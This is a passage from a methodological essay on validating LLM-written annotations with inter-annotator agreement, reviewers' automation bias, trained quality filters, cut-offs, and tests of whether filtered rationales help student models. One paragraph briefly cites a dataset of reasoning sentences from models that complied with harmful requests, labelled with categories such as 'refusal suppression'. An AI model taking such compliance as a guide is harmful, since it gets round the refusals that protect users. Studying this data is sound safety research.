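They agreed on 21 of 25 items, so the observed agreement *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.84. If each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed on a share *p<sub>e</sub>* of

$$\frac{13}{25}\cdot\frac{11}{25} + \frac{12}{25}\cdot\frac{14}{25} \approx 0.50.$$

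Kappa is the share of the remaining room that they filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.68.$$

These figures predate any discussion between the two annotators, as they should. Agreement after reconciliation mostly measures how well people compromise.

If two experts each accepted 73% of the stress rationales, they would agree on 61% by chance, so agreement on 80% would give a kappa of only 0.49. Kappa's correction for chance grows as one verdict becomes more common. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the students agreed on 90% of labels for commercial issues and 88% for fiscal policy. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was 0.73 for fiscal policy but only 0.37 for commercial issues, because commercial issues rarely came up.

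The experts don't all need to judge every item, but the set of items they share can't be tiny. Even with 150 shared items and 80% agreement, kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.65.

Even one expert can test other people's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert on German hate speech relabelled 120 TikTok items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the workers themselves. This suggests that the crowd's labels contained a usable signal despite a lot of noise from individual workers.

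### The ceiling on a classifier's score

The experts' errors limit what a test can show about a quality classifier. Suppose an expert's verdict is right with probability *q*, a classifier's with probability *c*, and their errors are independent. With two possible verdicts, they match with probability

$$cq + (1-c)(1-q).$$

A perfect classifier has *c* = 1, so it scores *q*. Two equally good experts who agree on 80% of items are each right about 89% of the time under the same assumptions, so a perfect classifier would score about 89% against either of them. One that scored 95% would probably have learned to reproduce that expert's judgments, including their mistakes. Nobody could use these verdicts to show that a classifier judges better than the expert.

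A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time if their errors were independent, which would raise the ceiling. In practice the gain is smaller, because experts struggle with the same hard items.

It makes sense to spend the extra expert time on the test portion, and to set that portion aside before training any classifier. A fifth of the stress sample would be 106 items, about 29 of them bad. If the classifier caught 20 of the 29, the interval for its catch rate would run from 51% to 83%, so a fifth is not a large test portion. Chunks from the same Reddit post should go on the same side of the split, since a classifier could otherwise recognise a post from training. The test items should also not be used to revise the rubric or the prompts, a separation that the audit of email codes lacked.

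### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Reading a rationale in order to check it can change an expert's mind. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers relabel items with no help, with a model's label, or with its label and explanation. According to Megagon Labs' summary of the study, more help made the workers more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, seeing its label lowered their accuracy, and adding the explanation made no difference.

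Later experiments show how strongly a model's suggestions can influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers mark themes in conversations about vaccines and city life. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels for the vaccine conversations, a majority of five workers chose 40% of them. When workers could see the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 appearances to 19. Seeing the suggestions did not make the workers faster.

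The themes are open to interpretation, so the aided labels aren't necessarily worse, but they are useless for testing the model. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. High agreement between two reviewers who saw the same suggestion is equally weak evidence, because both may have followed it.

A well-written argument can also make a wrong answer look better. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate answers to commonsense questions from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). When GPT-4o argued for them, wrong answers gained nearly half a point, while right answers lost 0.26 to 0.44 points, perhaps because defending the obvious makes people suspicious. The baseline ratings came from an earlier study, so different raters may explain some of these shifts.

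Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which errors reviewers miss. They gave 2,784 crowd workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions with a value supposedly extracted by AI. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions. Most faults in a stress rationale are of this last kind, because to catch them a reviewer has to know what counts as an evaluation or as present stress.

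In one experiment, workers who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion as wrong rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Workers with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment when discussing *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

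All four experiments used crowd workers or other non-specialists. Psychologists may be harder to sway about stress, but that is a guess, and several precautions are cheap:

- **Judge first, then look.** The expert reads the post, records a verdict and a likely stimulus, and only then opens the rationale. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked in this order. They kept their independent judgements and could still benefit when the model had spotted something they had missed.
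- **Don't charge for a rejection.** If rejecting a rationale means writing a better one, experts have a reason to accept it. A separate person can do the rewriting.
- **Measure the pull.** *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests comparing independent human labels with model labels that people have verified. A team could do this on 100 posts by showing the rationale to only one of two experts, chosen at random for each post.
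- **Plant some failures.** A few rationales with deliberately contradictory steps show how many such errors the experts catch.

Experts shown arguments for both verdicts might reject too many good rationales. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, showing both sides largely cancelled the boost to wrong answers, but it also lowered ratings of right answers by 0.65 to 0.75 points.

### Comparing items instead of proportions

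Some teams check machine labels by comparing overall label frequencies rather than individual items. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 56,931 sentences from the written reasoning of models that complied with harmful requests. Each sentence has one of 16 labels, such as "refusal suppression". People labelled 691 sentences in two groups, with agreement (Fleiss's kappa) of 0.74 and 0.80, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset. To validate the machine labels, the team compared how often each label occurred in the human and machine portions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.035 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for proportions with no overlap.

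Labels can be poor even when their proportions match, although the team calls this match strong consistency. Of all the sentences, 68.9% are labelled harmful, 8.5% safety-preserving and 22.6% neutral. A program that ignored the text and assigned these labels at random in the same proportions would have a divergence of about zero, yet it would match the existing labels on only 53% of sentences. Accurate labels could also fail the check, because the human portion covers just 13 reasoning traces and the proportions could differ in other traces.

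An item-level check would mean having Claude label the 691 human-labelled sentences again. This would cost about 27 cents, since its labels for the whole dataset cost $22.38. The team would only have to exclude sentences that serve as examples in the prompt.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine labels item by item. GPT-4o mini labelled a model's answers to mathematics problems as right or wrong, and people then labelled 1,000 of the answers from each of three datasets. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of those answers. The team trained on GPT-4o mini's labels and, for the model whose answers people had checked, tested on the human labels.

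To judge whether a model's rate of agreement with experts is good, readers need to know how often the experts agree with one another. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents at work. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time.

### Tests for replacing annotators

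If a model agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another, a team may want it to take over their work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a formal test. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person, and compare both that person's label and the model's with the labels of the others.
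2. Count the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does (*ρ<sup>f</sup>*), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (*ρ<sup>h</sup>*). Ties count for both.
3. Test whether *ρ<sup>f</sup>* is significantly greater than *ρ<sup>h</sup>* − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the higher cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
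4. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance for experts is large. Suppose a model does better than each of three experts on 10% of items, worse on 20% and equally well on the rest. Then *ρ<sup>f</sup>* is 0.8 and *ρ<sup>h</sup>* is 0.9. With 100 items the model narrowly fails, but with 150 it passes, although it does worse than every expert twice as often as it does better. A pass therefore means the model is good enough for its price, and a team that cares more about quality should choose a smaller *ε*.

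Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt on nine of ten datasets. But overall results can hide weaknesses. GPT-4o passed on a dataset about emotional support for queer young people, yet every model failed on four of the dataset's ten aspects, often ones that require emotional or contextual understanding. For stress rationales, it would make sense to test label, reasoning and format separately.

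The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks whether agreement across the dataset falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. On Dreaddit, where agreement among people is 0.47, agreement can fall to about 0.42 at the panel size used to set that default. The test often needs only about 100 items.

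Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed the test in 35% of model-dataset pairings with a standard reasoning prompt, and in 47% when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because the annotators then share too little judgement for a model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while misrepresenting a smaller group of annotators.

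In their standard form, both tests need at least three human judgements per item, so a team with two experts can't run either on its rationales. But Calderon and colleagues describe a variant that compares the model with a single expert.

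## Training the quality classifier and choosing its cut-off

A quality classifier is trained on the experts' verdicts and used to assess annotations they never saw. It scores each annotation separately by how likely an expert would be to accept it. The team then chooses a cut-off and removes every annotation that scores below it.

*Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) is the best-documented early test of the method. The researchers had GPT-3 write ATOMIC-10x, a collection of about 6.5 million statements that each join an everyday event to an inference, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". GPT-3 generated 165,000 events, and a smaller version of it wrote up to ten inferences per event for each of seven relations, such as what X wants afterwards. Crowd workers then judged 10,000 random statements, with one verdict per statement. West and colleagues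 trained a RoBERTa classifier, which they call a critic, on these verdicts and ran it over the whole collection.

A filter's *precision* is the share of kept annotations that are good, and its *recall* is the share of good annotations that it keeps. Suppose 70 of 100 annotations are good, and the filter keeps 75, of which 65 are good. Its precision is 65/75, or 87%, and its recall is 65/70, or 93%. The residual error rate is the share of kept annotations that are bad, here 10/75, or 13%.

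The same filter scores lower as a detector of bad annotations. It removes 25 annotations, 20 of them bad, so its precision is 80%. It catches 20 of the 30 bad annotations, so its recall is 67%. F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is 0.90 in the first description and 0.73 in the second. Readers therefore need to know which class a published F1 score refers to before they can interpret it.

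### What the classifier reads

A classifier can only detect faults that are evident from its input. A classifier given only the rationale, for example, could not detect that the invented rationale about the dog in hospital understates the threat of eviction.

West and colleagues measured this effect by hiding parts of each statement from the critic. The scores below are average precision, which is precision averaged over all cut-offs. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of good statements.

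| What the critic reads | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random ranking) | 79.3 |
| Inference only | 81.9 |
| Event only | 86.2 |
| Both, but not how they fit together | 87.1 |
| Both together | 94.0 |

About half of the critic's advantage over chance came from detecting awkward wording within one part of a statement, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". The other half came from detecting parts that don't fit together, such as a man who cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt. Much of a critic's good overall score can therefore come from detecting faults that take little understanding of the statement to find.

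For a stress annotation, the sensible input is the post, the label and the full rationale, with a marker between them. The posts in CogInstruct average 69 words and the rationales 75, so all three normally fit within RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The original RoBERTa was trained on English text, so Weibo posts need either a multilingual model or translation. The input should probably omit which stage produced the rationale, because the classifier could use that information to reject most answer-conditioned rationales regardless of their content.

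Another option is to train the classifier on computed features, which are easier to inspect than raw text, but someone has to design them first. The verifier that Wang, Kim and colleagues built for crowd relabelling uses 150 features, of which 70 describe the text, 7 the label and 73 the explanation. They include how readable the text is, how confident the model was and how well the explanation supports the label. Megagon Labs reports that the verifier found wrong labels better than the model's own confidence did.

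### Training on a few hundred verdicts

West and colleagues got their best critic by starting from a RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. This seems a good starting point for rationales too, since an expert also has to judge whether the verdict follows from the steps.

They split their 10,000 verdicts into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for a final test. In a smaller experiment they used only 2,000 verdicts per critic, which gives some idea of what the extra verdicts were worth:

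| Verdicts | Accepted before filtering | Accepted with about 80% kept | Accepted with about 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.3% | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 78.5% | 88.4% | 96.4% |

The smaller experiment had only 300 test statements, so its percentages could be off by about five points. But the CogInstruct team had 531 verdicts, about a quarter of the smaller number. Stress rationales are also longer and harder to judge than one-line statements.

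An ordinary classifier trained on 388 favourable verdicts and 143 unfavourable ones tends to favour the larger class, because accepting a doubtful item is usually right. One remedy is to weight the classes equally in training, so that each bad example counts 388/143 ≈ 2.7 times as much as a good one. The weighting also shifts the scores, so a score of 0.5 no longer means an even chance that an expert would accept the annotation.

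With so few bad examples, a single held-out test set is wasteful. In five-fold cross-validation, the team splits the verdicts into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every annotation has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. If the classifiers catch 70% of the bad annotations, the margin of error is about 7 points using all 143 bad annotations, but about 17 points using only the 29 in a one-fifth test set. The team should still choose the cut-off before looking at its final test items, or the result will be too favourable.

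### The price of a strict cut-off

West and colleagues had three people rate each of 3,000 statements to measure the effect of different cut-offs. The first two columns come from their study, and the others are calculated from those two. "Good" means most raters accepted the statement.

| Statements kept | Accepted by raters | Good statements kept | Bad statements removed | Good share of the newly removed |
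|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 78.5% | 100% | 0% | |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 58% | 42% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 73% | 69% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 90% | 83% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 94% | 90% |

The mildest cut-off removed more than half of the bad statements but only 12% of the good ones. The remaining statements had a higher acceptance rate than a human-written collection of the same kind (86.8%). The strictest cut-off kept only about 47% of the good statements, or 2.4 million of 5.1 million.

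The last column is the most useful for choosing a cut-off. Going from 3.0 to 2.5 million statements removed roughly nine good statements for every bad one. The ratio is imprecise because it depends on a difference of 1.1 points between two acceptance rates, but most of what the critic removed at that stage was clearly sound. Losing good statements can make sense when each one costs a tenth of a cent, as GPT-3's did, but a team with 5,295 posts can't simply make more posts.

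A simple rule follows if the team can say how harmful a bad annotation is. If one bad annotation does as much harm as *h* good ones do good, an annotation is worth keeping only if its chance of being good exceeds

$$\frac{h}{h+1}.$$

For *h* = 4 the cut-off is 80%, and for *h* = 9 it is 90%. The rule only works if the scores behave like probabilities. To check this, the team can group the held-out annotations by score and see, for example, whether experts accepted about 80% of those near 0.8.

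West and colleagues also tested whether strict filtering leaves a narrow set of safe, similar statements, and were surprised to find less repetition in the most strictly filtered version. When they removed inferences whose wording overlapped heavily with others for the same event and relation, 80% of that version remained, compared with about 68% of the full collection. They suggest that GPT-3 may use stock phrasing when it writes nonsense.

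The percentage may have risen simply because the filter left fewer statements. GPT-3 wrote up to ten inferences for each event and relation, and if only four of the ten remain, fewer can overlap. Random deletion would also raise the percentage, so a fair test would compare the critic with random deletion of the same size. The absolute number of distinct statements fell from 4.4 million to 2.0 million.

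### What CogInstruct's counts imply

The CogInstruct team's experts accepted 73.1% of their sample, but its filter kept 80.9% of the pool. If the sample was typical, the residual error rate is at least 9.6%, as calculated earlier, though sampling error could put that minimum anywhere from about 5% to 14%. If the pool held 5,565 annotations, as the printed stage counts imply, the estimated minimum drops from 9.6% to 5%.

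The minimum applies to a filter that never removes a good annotation. The table shows the results if the filter removes some good annotations but still keeps 80.9% of the pool.

| Good annotations kept | Bad annotations caught | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% | 9.6% |
| 95% | 57% | 14.2% |
| 90% | 44% | 18.7% |
| 81% (random removal) | 19% | 26.9% |

The last row is a practical maximum, because only a filter that did worse than chance could exceed it. If the team also removed the 143 annotations that its experts rejected, the maximum falls to about 24.5%. The true rate is probably somewhere in the middle, but the counts aren't enough to narrow it further.

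Wang and colleagues could have produced a cleaner dataset just by raising the cut-off. A filter that keeps a larger share of annotations than experts would pass must keep some bad ones, however well it ranks them. The usual default cut-off of 0.5 would make the filter this lenient when 73% of the training data is positive, but the team doesn't say what cut-off it used. Even a perfect classifier could have kept at most about 4,070 annotations if fewer than 5% of those kept were to be bad.

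### Predicting errors from the wording

A classifier can sometimes detect wrong labels without being given the item. The best evidence comes from Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026). They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in mathematics lessons with "talk moves", such as restating a pupil's answer or pressing for a reason, and give a short rationale for each label. They then compared the resulting 30,300 annotations with labels by trained educators.

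Their best classifier was a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote on whether the label is right, based only on which words the rationale contains. On 6,110 held-out annotations, it reached a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.83.

These figures appear to measure how well the classifier recognises correct labels, although the abstract presents them as success in finding errors. The target variable is whether the label was correct, and the results section explains the high recall as a low risk of discarding valid labels. On that reading, the published scores imply that about 54% of the labels were correct. A filter that accepted everything would then have an F1 of 0.70. The random forest caught about 76% of the errors and discarded 15% of the correct labels, which lowered the error rate from 46% to 19%. This is a useful improvement from word counts alone, but 19% is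 still a high error rate for training data.

Ahtisham and colleagues also looked for the cues behind these predictions. Rationales for wrong labels were five times more likely to hedge with words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to contain words such as "think" and "realize". Rationales for correct labels used more causal words such as "because", but the difference was tiny (0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12). Contrast words such as "however" made no difference.

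Wrong labels usually had longer rationales, but the pattern reversed for the move in which a teacher asks pupils to respond to one another's ideas. A model has to mention the teacher and at least two pupils to justify that label properly, so labels with short rationales were more often wrong. A rule that penalised long rationales would have removed the better ones for this move.

Hedging in a rationale also doesn't always mean that the model doubted its label. The study's example of a wrong rationale describes a teacher who clarifies that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The word "might" is part of the lesson, so it doesn't indicate how sure the model was of its label. The sentence also contains "because", which the study associates with correct labels.

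It is unclear whether such cues would work for a different annotator model. The classifier had an F1 above 0.85 on labels from GPT-5 and o3, but only 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Part of this gap could come from differences in how often each model was right, which also affect F1. Ahtisham and colleagues warn that errors may become harder to spot as models write more fluently. They did not test the classifier on a model absent from its training data, which would be easy to do by training on three of the models and testing on the fourth.

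Some of the other cues depend on the labels. Restating means repeating a pupil's words exactly, so "verbatim" was a sign that a "restating" label was correct, and "clarify" was a sign that it was wrong. A classifier for stress rationales would have to learn different words.

A filter based on these cues could also favor rationales that sound confident. Hedging is often appropriate in a stress rationale because the evaluation step concerns the writer's private thoughts, which a short post may not reveal. If the filter removes "the writer may see this as a threat" and keeps "the writer sees this as a threat", the student model learns to express more certainty than the evidence supports. A team can test for this by adding hedges to 50 accepted rationales and removing them from 50 rejected ones. If the scores change a lot, the classifier is responding to tone.

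### Alternatives to a trained classifier

The other methods mostly cost less expert time, but several of them check only the label.

| Method | What the team needs | Does it check the rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Hundreds or thousands of expert verdicts | Yes |
| Prompted judge | One model call per item, and some verdicts to test it | Yes |
| Model confidence | Access to the model's word probabilities | Indirectly |
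| Confident learning | A label for every item and a model that predicts labels | No |
| Iterative label refinement | About 50 labelled items | No |
| Expert review of doubtful items | One of the methods above, plus expert time | Yes |

A prompted judge is the quickest quality classifier to set up. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled images and short texts, then a model estimated the probability that each label was wrong. Judges usually did better when they reasoned before giving their estimate. This approach came first on four of six datasets, ahead of having the judge criticise the annotator's reasoning. The best judge was typically a different model from the annotator. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small labelled sample, then using the best as annotator and the second-best as judge.

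The effect on the finished system can be small, though. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) compares the same batches of annotations with and without a prompted filter in a customer-support system. It reports that the filter raised the citation score from 0.112 to 0.131 and left the correctness of responses at 0.880.

Filtering by model confidence takes almost no extra computation if the model's probabilities are available, but it has performed poorly. West and colleagues tried filtering by the probability GPT-3 assigned to its own statements, and their critic did better at every level of precision and recall. Lin and colleagues found that methods based on word probabilities beat the best text-only judge on only two of six datasets, partly because the strongest models didn't provide the probabilities. More fundamentally, filtering by confidence can't catch mistakes that a model makes with high confidence.

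Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a method for finding labels that are inconsistent with the rest of the data. A classifier predicts the label of every item without having trained on that item. For each label, the method then averages the probability that the classifier gives that label across the items that carry it. If the average is 0.8 for "non-stressed", a post labelled "stressed" becomes suspect when the classifier gives "non-stressed" a probability of 0.8 or more. In CogInstruct every rationale already ends in the gold label, so the method could only find doubtful gold labels. Finding these would still be worthwhile before asking GPT-4o to justify them.

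Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, go further and replace the labels. A language model first sorts items into a "positive" and a "negative" pile, both with mistakes. Let *θ<sub>p</sub>* and *θ<sub>n</sub>* be the true shares of positives in the two piles. If *R<sub>p</sub>* and *R<sub>n</sub>* are a classifier's average losses on the piles when every item counts as positive, its average loss on the truly positive items is

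$$\frac{(1-\theta_n)\,R_p - (1-\theta_p)\,R_n}{\theta_p-\theta_n}.$$

With 80% positives in the first pile and 30% in the second, this comes to 1.4*R<sub>p</sub>* − 0.4*R<sub>n</sub>*. The subtraction cancels the negatives in the first pile, so the classifier can train as if it had clean labels. A similar formula covers the negatives. The classifier then sorts all the items again, and the process repeats.

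The method still needs some labels to estimate the share of positives in each pile. Asano and colleagues used 50 labelled examples for this, and accuracy generally rose over five rounds on tasks that included fake news and the safety of chatbot answers. A rival method that used only high-confidence predictions did poorly on two of the three easier tasks. When the two piles contain almost the same share of positives, the denominator approaches zero and the method has little information to learn from. It hardly helped in one case where accuracy started at about 60%.

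A prompted judge could sort rationales into acceptable and unacceptable piles, and experts could then check 25 from each. This might work, but Asano and colleagues did not test it, and with so few checks the estimated share of acceptable rationales in each pile could be off by about 15 percentage points.

### Sending doubtful items to people

All these methods rank items, and a team can have people relabel the lowest-ranked ones instead of deleting them. Wang, Kim and colleagues did this with the labels that had the lowest scores, and Lin and colleagues did it with the labels their judge rated most suspicious. When people corrected between 10% and 34% of the labels, depending on the dataset, models trained on the result came within two points of models trained on human labels alone for five of the six datasets. But the researchers set each percentage equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate, which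 a team with unlabelled data would have to estimate.

*A Human-in-the-Loop Pipeline for Multi-Class SRL Classification* (Kissmehl, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this kind that found many errors. A language model had sorted students' messages to chatbots by learning strategy, and a program flagged labels whose messages looked unlike human-labelled examples of the same strategy. Of 197 flagged labels, 120 were wrong. The first batch of 50 contained 42 errors, and the next three batches contained between 24 and 28 each. The paper doesn't give an error rate for unflagged labels, so it isn't clear how much better this was than reviewing labels at random.

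They also tried keeping the doubtful labels but giving them less weight in training. Counting each machine label 0.4 times as much as a human one raised the F1 score averaged over the classes from 0.328 to 0.371, with no additional review. Once people had corrected the 197 labels, the best weight was 0.9. Scores varied a good deal between versions of the data, so these gains are uncertain, but down-weighting takes little effort to try.

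At two minutes each, an expert could have reviewed all 1,013 annotations that CogInstruct's filter removed in about 34 hours. If the filter kept 95% of the good annotations, nearly 200 of the removed ones were good. As in the spot-check, experts should judge each annotation before seeing the model's judgment. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions from a model made crowd workers more confident in their work, which makes a wrong suggestion harder to notice.

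### Ways a filter can fail

The classifier's most likely failure is learning a shortcut. Most of the posts that needed the answer-reflection prompt were probably non-stressed, and many of those probably contained alarming words. If experts rejected many of the rationales for these posts, the classifier could learn to reject any rationale that pairs alarming words with a "non-stressed" label, regardless of its reasoning. It would then delete good rationales for posts like the one about the grateful friend.

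Overall precision and recall can hide uneven filtering, so a team should report the share of annotations the filter keeps for each label, source and pipeline stage. If the filter rejects 10% of the "stressed" annotations and 35% of the "non-stressed" ones, experts should read a sample of the rejected "non-stressed" annotations before anyone deletes them.

Correct labels are harder to preserve in rare classes. Among the labels that people reviewed for Kissmehl and colleagues, filtering reduced the number marked "rehearsal" (repeating material to memorise it) from 47 to 3. The model had greatly overused the label, so removing many of them was justified. But the original data contained only three real examples of rehearsal, too few for a program to learn to recognise correct uses of the label. Training a separate classifier for each label can help when there is enough data. Ahtisham and colleagues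 did this for the talk move about responding to other pupils and raised F1 from 0.15 to 0.46, which is still poor.

A filter that works well on a single attempt can fail when the pipeline retries. Suppose that a bad rationale has a 30% chance of passing, and the pipeline asks for a new one after each rejection. If the attempts are independent and all bad, the chance that one of the first three passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A rationale that passes on the third attempt should therefore be trusted less than one that passes on the first.

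Teams also tend to look only at what a filter keeps. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* is a partial exception. It used one language model to discard TikTok comments that weren't about immigration, then had GPT-5.2 annotate 500 of the discarded comments to check whether any were relevant. The paper acknowledges that a check by people would be stronger, since two language models can miss the same relevant comments.

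Finally, a classifier can become outdated when the annotator model, the prompt or the source of the posts changes. West and colleagues trained a new classifier for each source of statements, using 2,000 new verdicts each time. Before filtering, raters accepted 65% of the statements from the weakest model and 79% of those from GPT-3. When only the best-scoring 30% were kept, raters accepted about 90% from every source. This shows that retraining works, but West and colleagues did not test an old classifier on a new model's output.

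A team that reuses a classifier should at least have experts judge a random sample of the annotations the classifier keeps from each new batch. If 10 of 100 sampled annotations are bad, the residual error rate is about 10%, give or take six points. That is precise enough to show that the classifier has stopped working, but detecting a slow decline would take several batches.

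## Does the filtered data train a better model?

Rationales may teach a student model something that labels alone do not, and removing the bad rationales may help further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three versions of their stress data, which allows a rough comparison for each claim. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Posts | Dreaddit | WBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
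| Labels only | 4,282 | 74.16 | 80.38 |
| Labels and unfiltered rationales | 5,295 | 76.81 | 88.29 |
| Labels and filtered rationales | 4,282 | 78.43 | 90.37 |

Most of the improvement came with the rationales. The students in the first and last rows trained on the same posts, and the one with rationales got about 15 more of the 357 Dreaddit test posts right and 32 more of the 316 WBSD posts. The middle row is harder to compare with the first because that student also trained on about 1,000 additional posts.

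Filtering alone adds 1.6 points on Dreaddit and 2.1 on WBSD, or about six posts in each test set. These gains are averages over five runs, so a lucky run is a less likely explanation. But the team doesn't report how much the runs varied, and repeated runs on the same few posts can't show how the models would do on others. If the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data disagreed on 60 of the 673 posts in the two test sets, a split of 36 to 24 in favor of the filtered model would produce the whole gain. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 16% of the time.

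The experiment also had no control that deleted 1,013 annotations at random. Filtering changed the quality of the data and the mix of posts. It also cut the number of training steps by about a fifth, because each student made a fixed number of passes over its data. Any of these changes could explain the six-post difference.

The comparison also measured the student model's labels, although the filter selected data by the quality of the reasoning in the rationales. Three psychology students rated 50 explanations and preferred the final student model's to those of Llama-3-8B with a generic chain-of-thought prompt, mainly for comprehension and depth. But nobody rated explanations from the student model trained on unfiltered rationales, so the study provides no evidence on whether filtering improved the student model's reasoning, the filter's main purpose.

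### Rationales can make a classifier worse

The large gain from rationales on stress is unusual for a classification task. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison. The team collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as detecting a writer's stance, and had a commercial model write 252,507 rationales, mostly with the gold label in the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5 models of several sizes in different ways. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks over three runs.

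| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

CogInstruct uses the second arrangement, which did worst at every size. The last row is the only method in the table that beat training on labels alone. Ordinary training gives a one-word label little weight next to a long rationale. Shi and colleagues instead averaged the loss over the label's pieces and the rationale's pieces separately, then added the two:

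$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\ell(y_t) + \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t}\ell(r_t),$$

where *y* is the label, *r* the rationale and *ℓ* the loss on one piece of text. The label then counts as much as the whole rationale, a change that would be worth trying on CogInstruct.

Shi and colleagues also examined 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter student was right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned first. Most errors came from misreading the text, and few from faulty logic. A student writing a rationale tends to go through the whole text, so it has more chances to misread something that doesn't matter to the answer.

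An older study found a similar result. Wu, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *Mitigating Misleading Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Selective Filtering*, fine-tuned a small T5 model on school science questions. The model scored 83.1% when it trained on answers alone and 77.7% when it had to write a rationale first. They then added a classifier that checks each rationale the model writes and has the model answer directly if the rationale looks invalid. They applied this filter when the model answered questions, not to the training data. It raised accuracy to 83.5%, so most of the gain was recovering the accuracy lost by writing rationales.

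The stress student may have gained so much because its rationales were short and followed steps chosen for the task, which may have made them harder to misread. The label-only student may also have been a weak baseline. It scored below GPT-4o on both test sets, although it had trained on thousands of labelled posts from those datasets and GPT-4o had not. A better-tuned label-only model might have narrowed the gap.

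Rationales look more useful when the student model will face new tasks. Shi and colleagues trained models on every task except the one they tested. Training on both rationales and labels, with a separate loss for each, beat training on labels alone in every reported case. The smallest model's score rose from 26.9% to 41.1% on a linguistics task. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 to 2.4 points, with each gain measured in a single run. A team that needs only one fixed set of labels has a weaker case for training on rationales, unless it also wants the explanations.

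### Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data

West and colleagues report the largest gain from filtering. They trained GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on three versions of a set of commonsense statements that GPT-3 wrote. Crowd workers then judged each trained model's inferences about 1,000 new inputs.

| Source of the training statements | Statements | Accepted in the training data | Accepted in the student's output |
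|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, milder filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| People | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |

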